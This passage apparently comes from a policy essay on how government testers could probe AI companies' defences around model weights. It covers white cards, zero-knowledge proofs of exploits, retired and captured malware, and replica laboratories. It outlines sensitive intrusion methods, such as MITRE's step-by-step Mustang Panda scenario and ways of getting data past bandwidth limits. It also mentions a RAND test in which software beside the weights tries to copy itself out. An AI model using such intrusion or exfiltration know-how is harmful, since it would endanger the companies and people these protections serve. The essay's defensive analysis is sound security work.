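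Newer figures suggest that software flaws have become more important compared with deceptive emails. In 2025, attackers used an exploit to get in in 32% of the intrusions whose entry point Mandiant could identify, and email phishing in only 6%. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often were probably all zero-days when attackers first used them, although other groups began using at least two of them after the vendors had released fixes. These figures cover attacks by criminals as well as states.

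Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). Of the 42 it could link to a type of attacker, it attributed 15 to state espionage groups and 18 to spyware companies (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026). State groups concentrated on firewalls, routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network. Most of these devices can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of zero-days in such devices is probably too low.

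All this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. Massacci and Di Tizio (2023), in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, quote the researcher Richard Clayton's worry that such data may describe "dim attackers getting caught rather than smart attackers getting through". They reply that even smart attackers come to light eventually, as those behind Stuxnet did, so a decade of reports should give a reasonably accurate picture. This is only partly convincing, because RAND's experts said that few elite operations ever become public.

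A more basic difficulty is that attackers tend to use the easiest method that works. If most victims fall for deceptive emails, the records will mostly show deceptive emails, even if the attackers had better methods available. The 13.5% figure therefore describes what states needed against their usual victims. An AI company with defences near SL5 would be an unusual victim, and a state that wanted its weights badly enough would move on to better methods once the easy ones failed.

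The earlier example can show roughly how much weight the opposing view deserves. Suppose that, in line with the studies, between 76% and 88% of vulnerable companies have a weakness that can be exploited without a zero-day, and that the testers still find it 80% of the time. A failed attack then lowers the probability that the company is vulnerable from 80% to somewhere between 55% and 62%. That change is substantial enough to make a restricted test well worth having for a company with ordinary defences. For a company that has already dealt with its ordinary weaknesses, the earlier figure of 79% is probably closer.

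The second, stronger part of the opposing view concerns defences that work however the attacker got in. Good Morning America reported that Joyce recommended limiting who can reach sensitive data, dividing the network into segments and having an administrator who pays attention to anomalies. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth slows a thief who used a zero-day just as much as one who guessed a password. If a restricted team gets far enough inside to test these defences and they hold, that is also useful evidence of how they would perform against elite attackers.

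A failed attack is still incomplete evidence, because an elite attacker might switch off the monitoring with a tool that the testers didn't use. If the testers never reached the inner defences, their failure doesn't show whether those defences work.

### What an honest test report should state

Readers of a test report need to know what the testers could have found. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends that testers who manipulate an AI system's behaviour specify the attacker they assumed, the number of trials, the success rate, the permissions they had and their assumptions about the environment. The paper is about proving that an attack succeeded, but a company needs the same details to interpret a failed attack.

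An invented report on a restricted test might contain the following entries.

| What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack vectors excluded | Zero-days, tampering with equipment, approaches to staff |
| Time and money spent | Ten people for 12 weeks; $900,000 |
| Access given | Network diagrams and one engineer's account |
| Attempts and results | 14 attempts: nine repelled, three partly successful, two inconclusive |
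| Furthest point reached | The internal code store; no attempt on the servers that hold the weights |
| Attacker class covered | OC3, except for recruiting insiders; no conclusion about OC4 or OC5 |

Inconclusive attempts should be recorded separately. *GreyZone* distinguishes attacks that a system resisted from runs with too little evidence to judge, because a timeout or a delivery failure does not by itself show resistance. If routine maintenance disconnected the testers' implant for a week, or the team ran out of time, the failure should not be credited to the company's defences.

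A government report would also have to describe the exclusions without revealing which capabilities the agency has. If it listed a browser exploit as held back, any reader would learn that the agency had one. The agency could avoid this by marking every vector on RAND's public list that the team did not try, whether or not the agency had the tools to try it. Someone with access to the agency's secrets would still have to judge how much the exclusions mattered. That person could put an estimated miss rate in a classified annex, and a cleared official could then repeat the calculation above with better figures.

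Regulators have already written rules of this kind for banks and other financial firms. The European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) sets requirements for a test's scope, methods and results, and for the repairs that follow. For AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels" for outside assessments of safety and security. A graded result suits a restricted test much better than a pass or a fail, as long as testers can't award a level without trying to imitate the attackers it covers.

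### How a bare "passed" could mislead

A company could tell customers, investors and regulators that it had withstood an attack by the NSA. The statement might be true but very misleading if the team had spent three weeks using only public tools. Few outsiders could correct it, because the details would probably be classified. The company also has a say in the rules of engagement, so it could ask the testers to leave out the attack route that worried it most, citing safety or privacy.

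Security researchers make a similar mistake even when secrecy isn't involved. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* examined 12 studies that proposed ways of deriving encryption keys from biological material. Several cited passing results on statistical randomness tests as evidence that the encryption was strong, but these tests check only whether the output looks random, and an attacker may still be able to reproduce it. Of 24 security claims in the studies, 14 had no adequate support and 10 had partial support, often because the researchers hadn't specified what kind of attacker they had in mind.

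An agency has its own reasons to call a failed attack a pass. A pass would let it tell Congress that it had tested the companies, without risking any valuable tool or admitting how much it had held back. It could also cite the result when someone asked for a harder test. The testers would be best placed to object because they know what they left out, but secrecy rules would probably stop them from doing so in public.

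## Can testers be granted the result of a secret capability without using it?

Testers who aren't allowed to use a secret exploit can skip the step that needs it. The organisers give them the access the exploit would have gained, and the attack continues from there. Testers call this a white card. According to SpecterOps' *white card tracking*, a guide to report-writing software for security testers, the term comes from the US military and means "a simulated event in an operational test".

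Commercial clients issue white cards when a system is too fragile or important to attack for real, or when breaking in would take too long. SpecterOps thinks lack of time may be the most common reason. It doesn't mention protecting a secret tool, but the same procedure would work for that.

### How a grant works

If an agency has a secret browser exploit that it doesn't want to use at an AI company, its testers could instead be granted the result the exploit would have produced.

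1. The testers ask for the access they want, such as control of one engineer's laptop with that engineer's permissions. They can ask while agreeing the rules of engagement, or later, when they get stuck.
2. Somebody rules on the request. In a commercial test the client does this. A government test would probably need a neutral referee, because the company has a reason to refuse and the agency won't want to tell it why the request is realistic.
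3. An employee who knows about the test installs the testers' ordinary remote-control software on the laptop, and the attack resumes there.
4. The referee records the grant's date, time, title and description, which are the details SpecterOps' software stores. The final report lists the grant separately from what the testers achieved themselves.

In an "assumed breach" test, testers start with the access that an attack would have gained them. Banerjee and Aarne want private firms to test this way when they try to corrupt a model. Giving testers an employee's account, instead of having them try to recruit the employee, is another example.

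### RAND's version

RAND makes expanded access a normal part of testing from SL3 upwards. The outside team receives the system's design and code, employee credentials, and any other access or information it asks for that would let it test a different part of the system. RAND reasons that a company at this level has to assume its attackers have unexpected advantages. They may be insiders, hold zero-days, or have spent longer studying the system than its developers did.

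RAND also requires testers to examine each independent security layer separately. A layer counts as independent only if the company believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. If testers get through any independent layer, RAND treats the whole system as having failed.

That rule is much stricter than it sounds. If each of the eight layers at SL5 independently has a 95% chance of surviving its test, all eight will survive about 66% of the time, so the company will fail about a third of its reviews. Yet an attacker who had to beat all eight would almost never succeed. RAND wants the spare layers because it expects the strongest states to rapidly produce zero-days and unexpected methods, and one such method may defeat several layers at once.

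RAND adds two tests at SL4. In one, a team starts on the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out. In the other, the company places software beside the weights, and that software continually tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. Neither test needs a secret exploit, because both start where the exploit would have taken the testers.

Testers in that position can check how fast data can actually leave. RAND's example of a hardware limit for SL4 is 5% of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take twenty years. But a compressed copy or part of the model might be enough for a thief, and RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the full size or less. Copying that much would take two years at most. If the testers find a forgotten connection that bypasses the limit, the theft could take only a few hours.

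### A test in three stages

Suppose an attacker has to get into an engineer's laptop, move from there to the weight servers, and export the weights, but the test's rules exclude the agency's browser exploit. The team tries deceptive emails and known flaws for several weeks but never gets into a laptop before the test ends. The company has learned a little about its defenses against the first step, but nothing about its defenses against the other two.

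With a grant, the company lets the team start from ten laptops in turn, whose owners have different jobs. The team reaches the weight servers from four of them. The referee then places the team directly on those servers, where it tries ten ways of sending out a dummy file, and two work. Someone who knows what the agency can do estimates that an elite state would have an 80% chance of entering unnoticed. The chance that an operation with one attempt at each stage succeeds is then:

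0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 6%

Raising the estimate for entry from 50% to 100% would only raise the answer from 4% to 8%. So the company could assume that an elite attacker always gets in, and the agency wouldn't have to reveal even a rough estimate of its abilities. This is probably the strongest argument for white cards, at least for the first stage of an attack.

There is more reason to doubt the other two numbers. Four successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. Those ranges are also calculated as if the attempts were independent, although the same team learns from each one.

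The team also used ordinary tools to attempt movement and export. An elite state that has one secret exploit for the laptop probably has others for the servers, so it would succeed at these steps more than 40% and 20% of the time. The referee can partly correct for this by issuing another grant whenever the team gets stuck. The number of grants the team needs is also a useful result. If the weights come out after one grant, the company has a serious problem. If the team needs five, each for a different product, an attacker would need five separate capabilities or one very good one.

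### Who may know what the agency can do

A referee who knows nothing about the agency's tools can't tell whether a request is realistic. So someone outside the hacking unit has to learn what the unit can do, unless the company accepts every grant without question.

The agency could brief two or three company employees who have security clearances. They know which products the company runs and could say whether an exploit would work on those versions. But a security chief who learned of an unfixed flaw in the company's browser would be in the uncomfortable position of having to leave colleagues exposed to it.

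The agency can avoid this by explaining the exploit to a neutral referee, who tells the company only where the testers will start. The NSA's *CDX White Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016) provides a modest precedent. It covered an exercise in which attackers took on networks defended by teams from several schools. The rules barred referees from telling one team about the methods or vulnerabilities that the attackers had used against another. If the exercise's leaders asked the referees to give defenders extra information, every team had to receive it. Both rules were presumably meant to keep the competition fair, and the schools had nothing comparable to model weights to protect. Still, the NSA has worked with referees who had to keep the attackers' methods to themselves.

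The agency could also describe a capability in a classified document and never run it. A cleared reviewer would compare the description with the company's list of software and ask how often the exploit had worked elsewhere. The company's logs could not expose the capability, because it would never touch the network. But the document could leak, as the CIA's Vault 7 files did, and nobody would have seen the exploit work against this company. A written description is good enough for a rough estimate of the chance of entry, since the example shows that precision matters little there, but it is weaker support for a claim that an attacker could defeat the last barrier before the weights.

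### What a grant gives away

A grant can expose the capability it is meant to protect. If a white card reads "assume that the team can cross this firewall", anyone who sees it has reason to suspect that the agency has an exploit for that firewall. An engineer might start looking for the flaw, and so might a foreign service that has stolen the test plan.

Suppose a company uses 20 security products and the agency has exploits for two of them. A foreign service that knows this, but not which two, would estimate a 10% chance that the agency has an exploit for any given product. The table shows how that estimate would change under three policies for a product named on a white card.

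| Policy for issuing grants | Chance that the agency has an exploit for a named product |
|---|---|
| Only the two products it can cross | 100% |
| Those two and nine decoys | 18% |
| All 20 products | 10% |

Uniform grants, as in the last row, reveal nothing about any particular product, but they would have to be the same at every company and not change over time. If a grant disappeared from the list a month after a vendor's update, readers could guess that the update had fixed the flaw the agency was keeping secret.

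The drawback is that the test would take longer and much of it would be unrealistic. The team would spend time attacking from behind 18 products that the agency can't get past, and the company might spend money fixing weaknesses that no attacker could reach.

An easier way to hide the exploit is to grant a position without saying how the team got there. An attacker could gain control of a laptop through its browser, an email attachment, a stolen password or a bribed technician, so granting control of the laptop reveals very little about the team's methods. This works less well deeper inside a well-defended company. If a single encryption device guards an isolated network, there may be only one or two ways past it, and a grant on the far side clearly implies that the exploit targets the device. Uniform grants are most useful in places like this, which the draft SL5 standard would make more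 common.

### Proving that an exploit exists without showing it

The company might reasonably ask how it knows the agency isn't bluffing. A partial answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on proving software flaws this way in a programme called SIEVE.

The two parties agree on an exact version of a program and on what counts as a flaw, such as writing data outside the memory set aside for it. A compiler turns the program into a circuit, a very large logical formula. The circuit outputs one if its input is a working exploit and zero otherwise, as SIEVE's manager, Josh Baron, explained to SC Media. The prover enters the secret exploit and uses a cryptographic protocol to convince the other party that the output was one, without revealing the exploit.

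DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes the first results. A team from the security company Trail of Bits locked a smart lock, threw away the key and broke in through the lock's small processor. The team then proved, without revealing its method, that it could break in. Its proofs for various flaws on that processor took 23 to 256 seconds to verify on a desktop computer.

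Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, moved on to larger programs, using three flaws that were already public and fixed. One was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*, by Galois, the company that led the work, reports how much faster the proofs had become by March 2024.

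| Program | Size (low-level instructions) | Steps needed to show the flaw | Time in the 2023 paper | Time in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter for a games console | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 1 min 33 s |
| FFmpeg, a video tool (part of it) | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 10 min 29 s |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 7 h 45 min |

The OpenSSL proof in the 2023 paper also required the two parties to exchange 460 gigabytes of data, which would be a nuisance for an intelligence agency but hardly an obstacle. A bigger difficulty is that agencies often target commercial programs whose source code they don't have. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) showed that a prover can work from the compiled program alone, without restricting the proof to a few narrow types of flaw.

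A browser is far larger than anything in the table, and none of these demonstrations covers a complete exploit chain. A proof that an exploit triggers a flaw doesn't show that the exploit would work on the company's configuration or get past its alarms. The method can't be used for a bribed employee or a device hidden in a server.

The main drawback for an agency is that the proof identifies the product. Cuéllar and colleagues hid the malicious input and where in the code the error occurred, but the other party still knew the program, the type of flaw and an upper limit on the number of steps. A company given such a proof for its firewall would know for certain that the firewall had a flaw, which a white card would only suggest.

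### Google's hidden circuits

Google's quantum computing team has tried something similar in public. In March 2026 it announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies with far fewer computing resources. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the company consulted the US government, then withheld the design and published a zero-knowledge proof that it existed.

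The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a design with similar requirements. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Google's most compact version needed 1,175 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and Schrottenloher's needed 1,192. His used about 10% fewer of the most demanding operations.

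Craig Gidney, who designed Google's version, had expected this. Gidney (2026) admits in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team's earlier papers already contained the key technique, but also gives three reasons why such secrets tend not to last. Announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, just knowing that a solution exists can help them find it, and a hostile party learns from the announcement whom to pressure for the details.

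The first two reasons also apply to white cards. Someone who knows that a firewall has a usable flaw can search it with much more confidence than someone who only suspects one. But a white card might reach a dozen people, whereas Google told the whole world, so the number who start looking would be far smaller. The clue in the earlier papers also made Google's secret unusually easy to uncover. I would therefore treat the two months as a warning rather than an estimate of how long a granted exploit would last.

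Google's proof system was also open to forgery. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm exploited errors in the program that counted a design's operations. The firm forged a proof of a design better than Google's, which supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations. No such design existed, but Google's software accepted the proof. Google has since fixed the errors, and its own scientific claims still stand.

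The tools behind such proofs also have flaws. Google used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) found 14 previously unknown flaws in such systems, all since repaired. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) points out that a compiler error can produce a valid proof about a program the developer never wrote. In September 2026, a bug in the proof software underlying the payment system Payy allowed a forged withdrawal that cost it about $1.9 million.

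A company that asked an agency for such a proof would be relying on complicated software to stop an organisation of expert hackers from cheating, so it would be sensible to have independent specialists check the software first. Even then, the proof wouldn't help the company repair anything, and Trail of Bits argues that these proofs can't replace eventually disclosing the details.

### Objections to granted results

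The report should not claim that the testers took the laptop, because that stage was granted. But in the example the team did reach the weight servers from four laptops and send out two dummy files, and those weaknesses would be just as useful to a dishonest employee as to a foreign state. Security staff may still dismiss the result because nobody broke in. The company can reduce such arguments by agreeing the grants in writing before the test, when nobody knows which results will be embarrassing.

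A grant never tests whether the company would notice the break-in, and this objection is harder to answer. A real exploit may crash the browser or trigger an alarm, and a good security team might stop the attack within minutes. The 80% in the example allows for this only because it is the chance of entering *unnoticed*, which depends on company alarms that the agency may know little about. Testers could imitate an exploit's side effects harmlessly, such as by crashing a browser and then running an unfamiliar program, and time the response. This would test the staff and their monitoring, but a state's exploit might leave fainter traces or none.

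Later stages of the test may also be too easy for the defenders, because the testers' ordinary remote-control software is probably easier to spot than a state's secret implant. If the staff catch it on the second day, the referee can let the team continue and record both the detection and the decision to continue, but the company still won't know whether it would have caught the better implant.

An agency also has reasons to understate what it can do. If it tells the referee that it can't cross a certain encryption device, the referee may refuse the grant, and the company may conclude that the device is safe. Requiring a zero-knowledge proof can expose an agency that claims an exploit it doesn't have, but no proof can rule out that an agency is hiding a better one.

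Uniform grants solve this for entry, since the company assumes the worst and doesn't have to trust what the agency says. They can't extend all the way to the weights, because if the referee grants every step, the attackers always win and the company learns nothing. At some point somebody has to decide whether a barrier would hold against an elite state, and the people best able to judge that work for the agency that wants to keep the answer secret.

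## Can retired exploits and captured foreign tools stand in for current ones?

A white card can put testers inside a company, but they still need tools to continue the attack, and ordinary remote-control software imitates a state's implant poorly. An agency could supply better tools without risking its current ones, either by handing over exploits it no longer needs or by copying a foreign service's tools. Testers would use these in adversary emulation, which means repeating the known behaviour of a particular attacker.

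### How testers copy an attacker

Analysts use reports and malware samples from past intrusions to break each intrusion into separate actions. They label these actions using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is the way of doing it. Each technique has a number, so T1566.001 always means an email with a malicious attachment. Testers then write tools that perform the same actions, run them on a practice network, and check which actions the defenders notice. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE uses this method to test commercial security products.

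In the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) tested products from 11 companies against imitations of two groups: Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. MITRE's *Scenario Overview* sets out the Mustang Panda attack in nine steps. The first six form one intrusion:

1. An employee opens an emailed document, follows a link and downloads an archive. A file in it starts a copy of ToneShell, a backdoor, which hides inside a legitimate Windows program.
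2. The attackers use ToneShell to find the file server and the domain controller, the machine that manages the network's accounts.
3. They move to the domain controller with a standard administration tool.
4. They copy its password database to crack elsewhere.
5. They set their access to restart automatically.
6. They compress files from the file server and send them out.

In the last three steps, the attackers infect another machine with a different backdoor, PlugX, steal more files and delete their traces.

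None of the nine steps in MITRE's *Mustang Panda Scenario* exploits a software flaw, so an agency could run the whole attack without using any of its exploits. The scenario gives the exact commands, the technique numbers, what a defender should see, and the public reports behind each action. The tester logs in as the employee and clicks on the lure, so the test doesn't measure whether real staff would fall for it. MITRE also gives the tester one of the passwords instead of requiring the tester to obtain it.

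In *Game of clones*, the security company Sophos, one of the participants, compared the imitation with published accounts of real attacks. It found that MITRE's ToneShell passed through the same sequence of Windows programs as the original. But MITRE used standard programs to collect and send out files. The real PlugX can do this itself, which would probably be harder to notice. Sophos still judged the realism high, but it has an interest in saying so because it advertises its results.

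### High scores and what they leave out

Vendors reported very good results. Sophos said it had correctly identified the technique in 86 of 90 actions, and AhnLab reported 100% protection in *Achieving 100% Protections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 7*. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned after the previous round that vendors who claimed 100% were probably selecting favourable results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition.

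Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* says more about the weaknesses. Three products, including Sophos's, blocked harmless activity in a test meant to catch false alarms. Many products could not monitor devices that did not run their software. MITRE also dropped one of the seven protection tests, in which an attacker manipulated the system that verifies users' identities, because it was too hard to tell the attack from legitimate administration. An AI company would have the same difficulty with an intruder who had taken over an administrator's account.

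The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's tests fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). MITRE's technology chief conceded that the team may have made the 2025 test too hard. Vendors that expected to do badly may have stayed away, which would make the published scores higher than the industry's average.

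Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) gives a much lower figure, based on more than 338 million simulated attacks. Picus sells such simulations, so it benefits from alarming results, and its figure isn't directly comparable with MITRE's scores. But the contrast is a good reason not to treat a high score in one emulation as a measure of how well a company would resist a state.

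### What a retired exploit can test

A retired exploit usually relies on an n-day, a publicly known flaw, so it works only on machines without the fix. Testers who find such a machine at an AI company learn something useful about how the company installs updates. Spies also exploit known flaws on unpatched machines. Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time* discusses a campaign in which attackers put known browser exploits on websites and relied on some visitors having outdated browsers. A Google researcher thought Russian services might have bought or stolen those exploits.

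A well-run company will have installed the fix for a retired exploit, so it would have to leave a few machines unpatched or build a matching old system for the test. In both cases the company has arranged for the exploit to work, so a successful break-in does not show that an attacker could have got in. The test measures what happens after the break-in, as it would with a white card.

A retired exploit has one advantage over a white card. It runs real attack code on the machine, so the company can find out whether its monitoring detects the break-in.

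A test on an old system will give misleading results if the system lacks newer protections or can't run the company's current security software. With open-source software, engineers could avoid this by removing only the fix for the flaw being tested from the current version. Real intruders could also exploit the unpatched machine, so the company would have to watch it closely and repair it as soon as the test ended.

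Revealing a retired exploit can still give away a technique that the agency uses elsewhere, or help a foreign ministry discover an old operation. Exploits that are safer for the agency to use are also usually easier for defenders to catch. For example, the agency would risk almost nothing by using an exploit as famous as EternalBlue, but security products are very likely to recognise it.

### Why familiar tools flatter the defenders

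Security products recognise much known malware by its signature, a pattern that identifies a particular file or piece of code. AhnLab reports that its software blocked the attack in two of its protection tests because a file the attacker had downloaded matched a known signature. A state's newly written program would have had no known signature to match, and the tests ended before the product had to recognise the attack by its behaviour.

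Defenders can do much better against a well-known tool than against a new one. Suppose, with invented figures, that signatures catch a well-known tool 70% of the time, and that behavioural monitoring independently catches any tool 40% of the time. The defenders will catch the well-known tool in 82% of tests (1 − 0.3 × 0.6), but a tool with no signature in only 40%. If testers rewrite the well-known tool so that signatures catch it just 10% of the time, the defenders will catch it in 46% of tests, which is much closer to the result for a new tool.

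MITRE has rewritten PlugX and ToneShell in this way, publishing source code from which testers can build programs that behave like the originals but aren't copies of the same files. Because this code is public, security companies can write signatures for the new versions too, so an agency would do better to keep its own code private.

Letting the attack continue after an alarm also helps. MITRE does this in its detection tests, where products are allowed to report an action but not block it. A company could then count alarms from signatures and alarms from behaviour separately, and give more weight to those from behaviour.

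A rewritten program still acts like the old one, so a defender who has read the public reports on ToneShell can look for the same unusual sequence of Windows programs, whoever wrote the code. But a state's next implant may do something that no report describes.

### How agencies get foreign tools

Testers can use captured foreign tools to test a company against a real opponent's methods without losing any American exploits. One source of these tools is US Cyber Command's hunt-forward missions. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026) says the command carried out more than two dozen of these missions in 2025. DefenseScoop reports that such missions have found Chinese malware in Latin American countries.

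Agencies can also take tools from other spies' active operations. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) calls this fourth-party collection and describes two forms. In the passive form, an agency with access to internet cables records the traffic between a rival's control server and its victims, which may include new malware sent to a target. In the active form, the agency breaks into the control server and installs its own implant. It can then copy what the rival stores there and watch the rival's operators log in.

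Outsiders can rarely observe passive capture of foreign tools, so public sources don't show how many the NSA holds. Part of the Shadow Brokers' leak may show which foreign hackers the agency knew about, according to a report quoted in *Spy v. Spy* (Dissent, 2018). But the agency could know about a group without having a working copy of its tools. An agency that records traffic may get an implant without the software that controls it, and would have to write that software before testers could use the implant.

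### Publishing foreign malware

Cyber Command publishes some of the malware it finds. On 5 November 2018, the day before the midterm elections, it posted its first sample to VirusTotal, a Google-owned collection of suspicious files that researchers can study. U.S. Cyber Command's *New CNMF initiative shares malware samples with cybersecurity industry* (2018) said the aim was to improve global cybersecurity. Internal documents obtained by Vice describe a more aggressive aim as well, to hinder foreign hackers by quickly getting antivirus software to detect their malware. Before a release, analysts judge how unusual the sample is and whether it is suitable, and the command declassifies it if necessary.

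The public posts later stopped, and by 2024 the command had gone nearly two years without one, according to The Record's *As Cyber Command evolves, its novel malware alert system fades away*. Yet its commander testified that missions in 2023 had led to "public releases" of more than 90 samples (SecurityWeek). Current and former members told The Record that staff were still uploading files without announcing them, which probably explains the discrepancy. The command also shares information directly with companies through its Under Advisement programme, which had more than a hundred members by 2026.

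Publishing a malware sample makes it much less useful for a test, because antivirus companies automatically build signatures from uploads to VirusTotal. An agency could run its test first and publish afterwards, but everyone else would stay unprotected in the meantime. Publishing at once is probably better for many samples. An AI company can then search its own network for the malware, which protects it against that tool more directly than a mock attack would.

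### The CIA's library of borrowed techniques

CIA documents in the Vault 7 leak describe a group called UMBRAGE that borrowed techniques from other hackers. WikiLeaks said the CIA could use these techniques to leave behind another country's "fingerprints". The Intercept's *WikiLeaks Files Show the CIA Repurposing Hacking Code to Save Time* (2017) found no such plan in the files. The group seems to have written short pieces of code that imitated other tools, so that CIA developers could combine them quickly. Some recorded keystrokes, captured passwords, destroyed data or avoided antivirus software.

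According to the documents, large, feature-rich tools are often costly and can have significant "CI value", meaning that a rival's counterintelligence service could learn a lot from them. Small pieces built for one job would reveal less. The CIA reproduced the behaviour it wanted without needing to run somebody else's program, which is a useful precedent for a test.

The library is weaker evidence that the CIA held rival states' best tools. Security researcher Robert Graham told The Intercept that everything mentioned in the documents was "extremely public code". One borrowed technique came from RawDisk, a commercial program that attackers had used against Sony, South Korean banks and Saudi Aramco. Investigators attributed those attacks to different countries, so a test implant built from common parts like these would give an outsider little reason to suspect the NSA or CIA.

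### The problems with captured tools

A captured program may do more than its new owners realise. ITPro's *Hackers hit with malware-ridden tools* describes a long-running campaign in which somebody added hidden remote-access software to hacking tools and offered them online, so that their users lost control of their own computers. A foreign implant could similarly contain a function that contacts its makers. Running it at an AI company might then give a foreign service the access that the test was supposed to help prevent. Rewriting the tool largely removes this danger, because the testers include only the functions they understand, but they may leave out whatever made the original effective.

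A test can also reveal to the rival which of its tools the agency has captured. Suppose the NSA has secretly copied a new implant from a Chinese control server. If a Chinese intruder at the AI company sees the same implant in a test, Chinese intelligence will know that somebody else has it. It may replace the implant and abandon the server, and the NSA could lose its view of every other victim. The NSA has to protect its access to that server as a source, so a captured tool can be as sensitive as an American one. Only tools the rival already knows are public avoid this problem, and security products probably have signatures for those.

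Finally, testers cannot copy an operation that nobody has detected. MITRE built its scenario from public reports, according to its *Mustang Panda* (2025), and even an agency with much better intelligence sees only part of what its rivals do. A test built from captured tools may therefore make an elite service look less skilled than it is, because the tools from its most careful operations are the least likely to be captured.

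### What each substitute preserves

The table compares the options on five qualities of a real state attack. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, since no public study has measured the options side by side.

| Quality | Retired exploit | Captured tool, unchanged | Foreign tool, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | The break-in only | Those built into the tool | Most of those on record |
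| Tool quality | High, but for older software | High, if the copy is complete | Depends on the programmers |
| Novelty | Low once public | High until someone publishes it | New code, familiar behaviour |
| Stealth | Real traces of a break-in, perhaps easy to recognise | Realistic until signatures exist | Fairly realistic |
| Scale | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Scale is the hardest part of a real operation to reproduce. In MITRE's plan, a few operators follow a fixed path, while an OC5 operation could try many routes at once for years. Automation lets testers repeat known attacks millions of times, but it doesn't supply the insiders, altered equipment and long preparation that such an operation could combine.

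An agency unwilling to use its current exploits could still offer a fairly demanding test. Testers could be given access by white card, as if they had already broken in, and then use a privately rewritten version of a foreign implant that is already public. The agency would give up little, and the company would learn much more about its monitoring than it would from an attack with ordinary commercial software. The company would still need testers to invent new behaviour if it wanted to learn how its staff would respond to something nobody has recorded.

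## Can classified tools be tried on replicas in government laboratories?

An agency could try its current secret tools on a copy of the equipment that guards an AI company's model weights. It would build and attack the copy in a classified laboratory, then tell the company what to repair. The tools could still leak from the laboratory, as the CIA's did from its own network. But they would not be exposed to the company's logs, its antivirus vendor or any foreign intruder on its network.

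The company would give the laboratory a list of its products, with their versions and settings. Laboratory staff would then assemble the same parts on a network with no outside connection. They would need several servers with AI accelerators (the specialised chips that run models), the management controllers on the servers' motherboards, the encryption devices that link buildings, and the software that controls who may run code near the weights. A dummy file would replace the weights. The agency's hackers could attack as often as they liked and reset the machines after each attempt. Afterwards, people with security clearances would turn the results into instructions for engineers who don't have clearances.

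The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) already asks companies to do something similar on a small scale, by testing a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the rest of the server can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned code. A government laboratory could run the same checks with tools that no company has.

No public account describes such a replica for an AI company, but government laboratories have been attacking copies of other systems for about twenty years.

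### The centrifuges used to test Stuxnet

When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, it handed over centrifuges bought from a Pakistani network. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by D'Ascanio (2015), reports that American officials later borrowed some of them for "destructive testing" of the Stuxnet worm. The worm stayed in the test computers for days or weeks, then changed the centrifuges' speed so suddenly that they broke apart. Computerworld's *Israel tested Stuxnet worm, says report* describes similar tests at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex, on machines virtually identical to Iran's. Deccan Herald's *Israeli weapon to stall Iran's atomic bomb* quotes an American expert as saying, "To check out the worm, you have to know the machines." All three accounts rely on anonymous officials and experts.

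Accounts also disagree about the size of the American replica. GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), based on an interview with the reporter David Sanger, calls it full-scale. Sanger's own newspaper article describes small-scale tests, which officials spread over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not figure out their purpose. The article is more believable on this point, because Natanz had about 5,000 centrifuges running and the testers had borrowed only some of Libya's. Tests on a replica of an AI company's systems could also be small, because testers would not need a whole data centre to find out whether one server protects its memory.

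Before the Americans and Israelis could build a replica of Natanz, they had to sneak in a program called a beacon to map its electronics, whereas an AI company could give government testers its plans.

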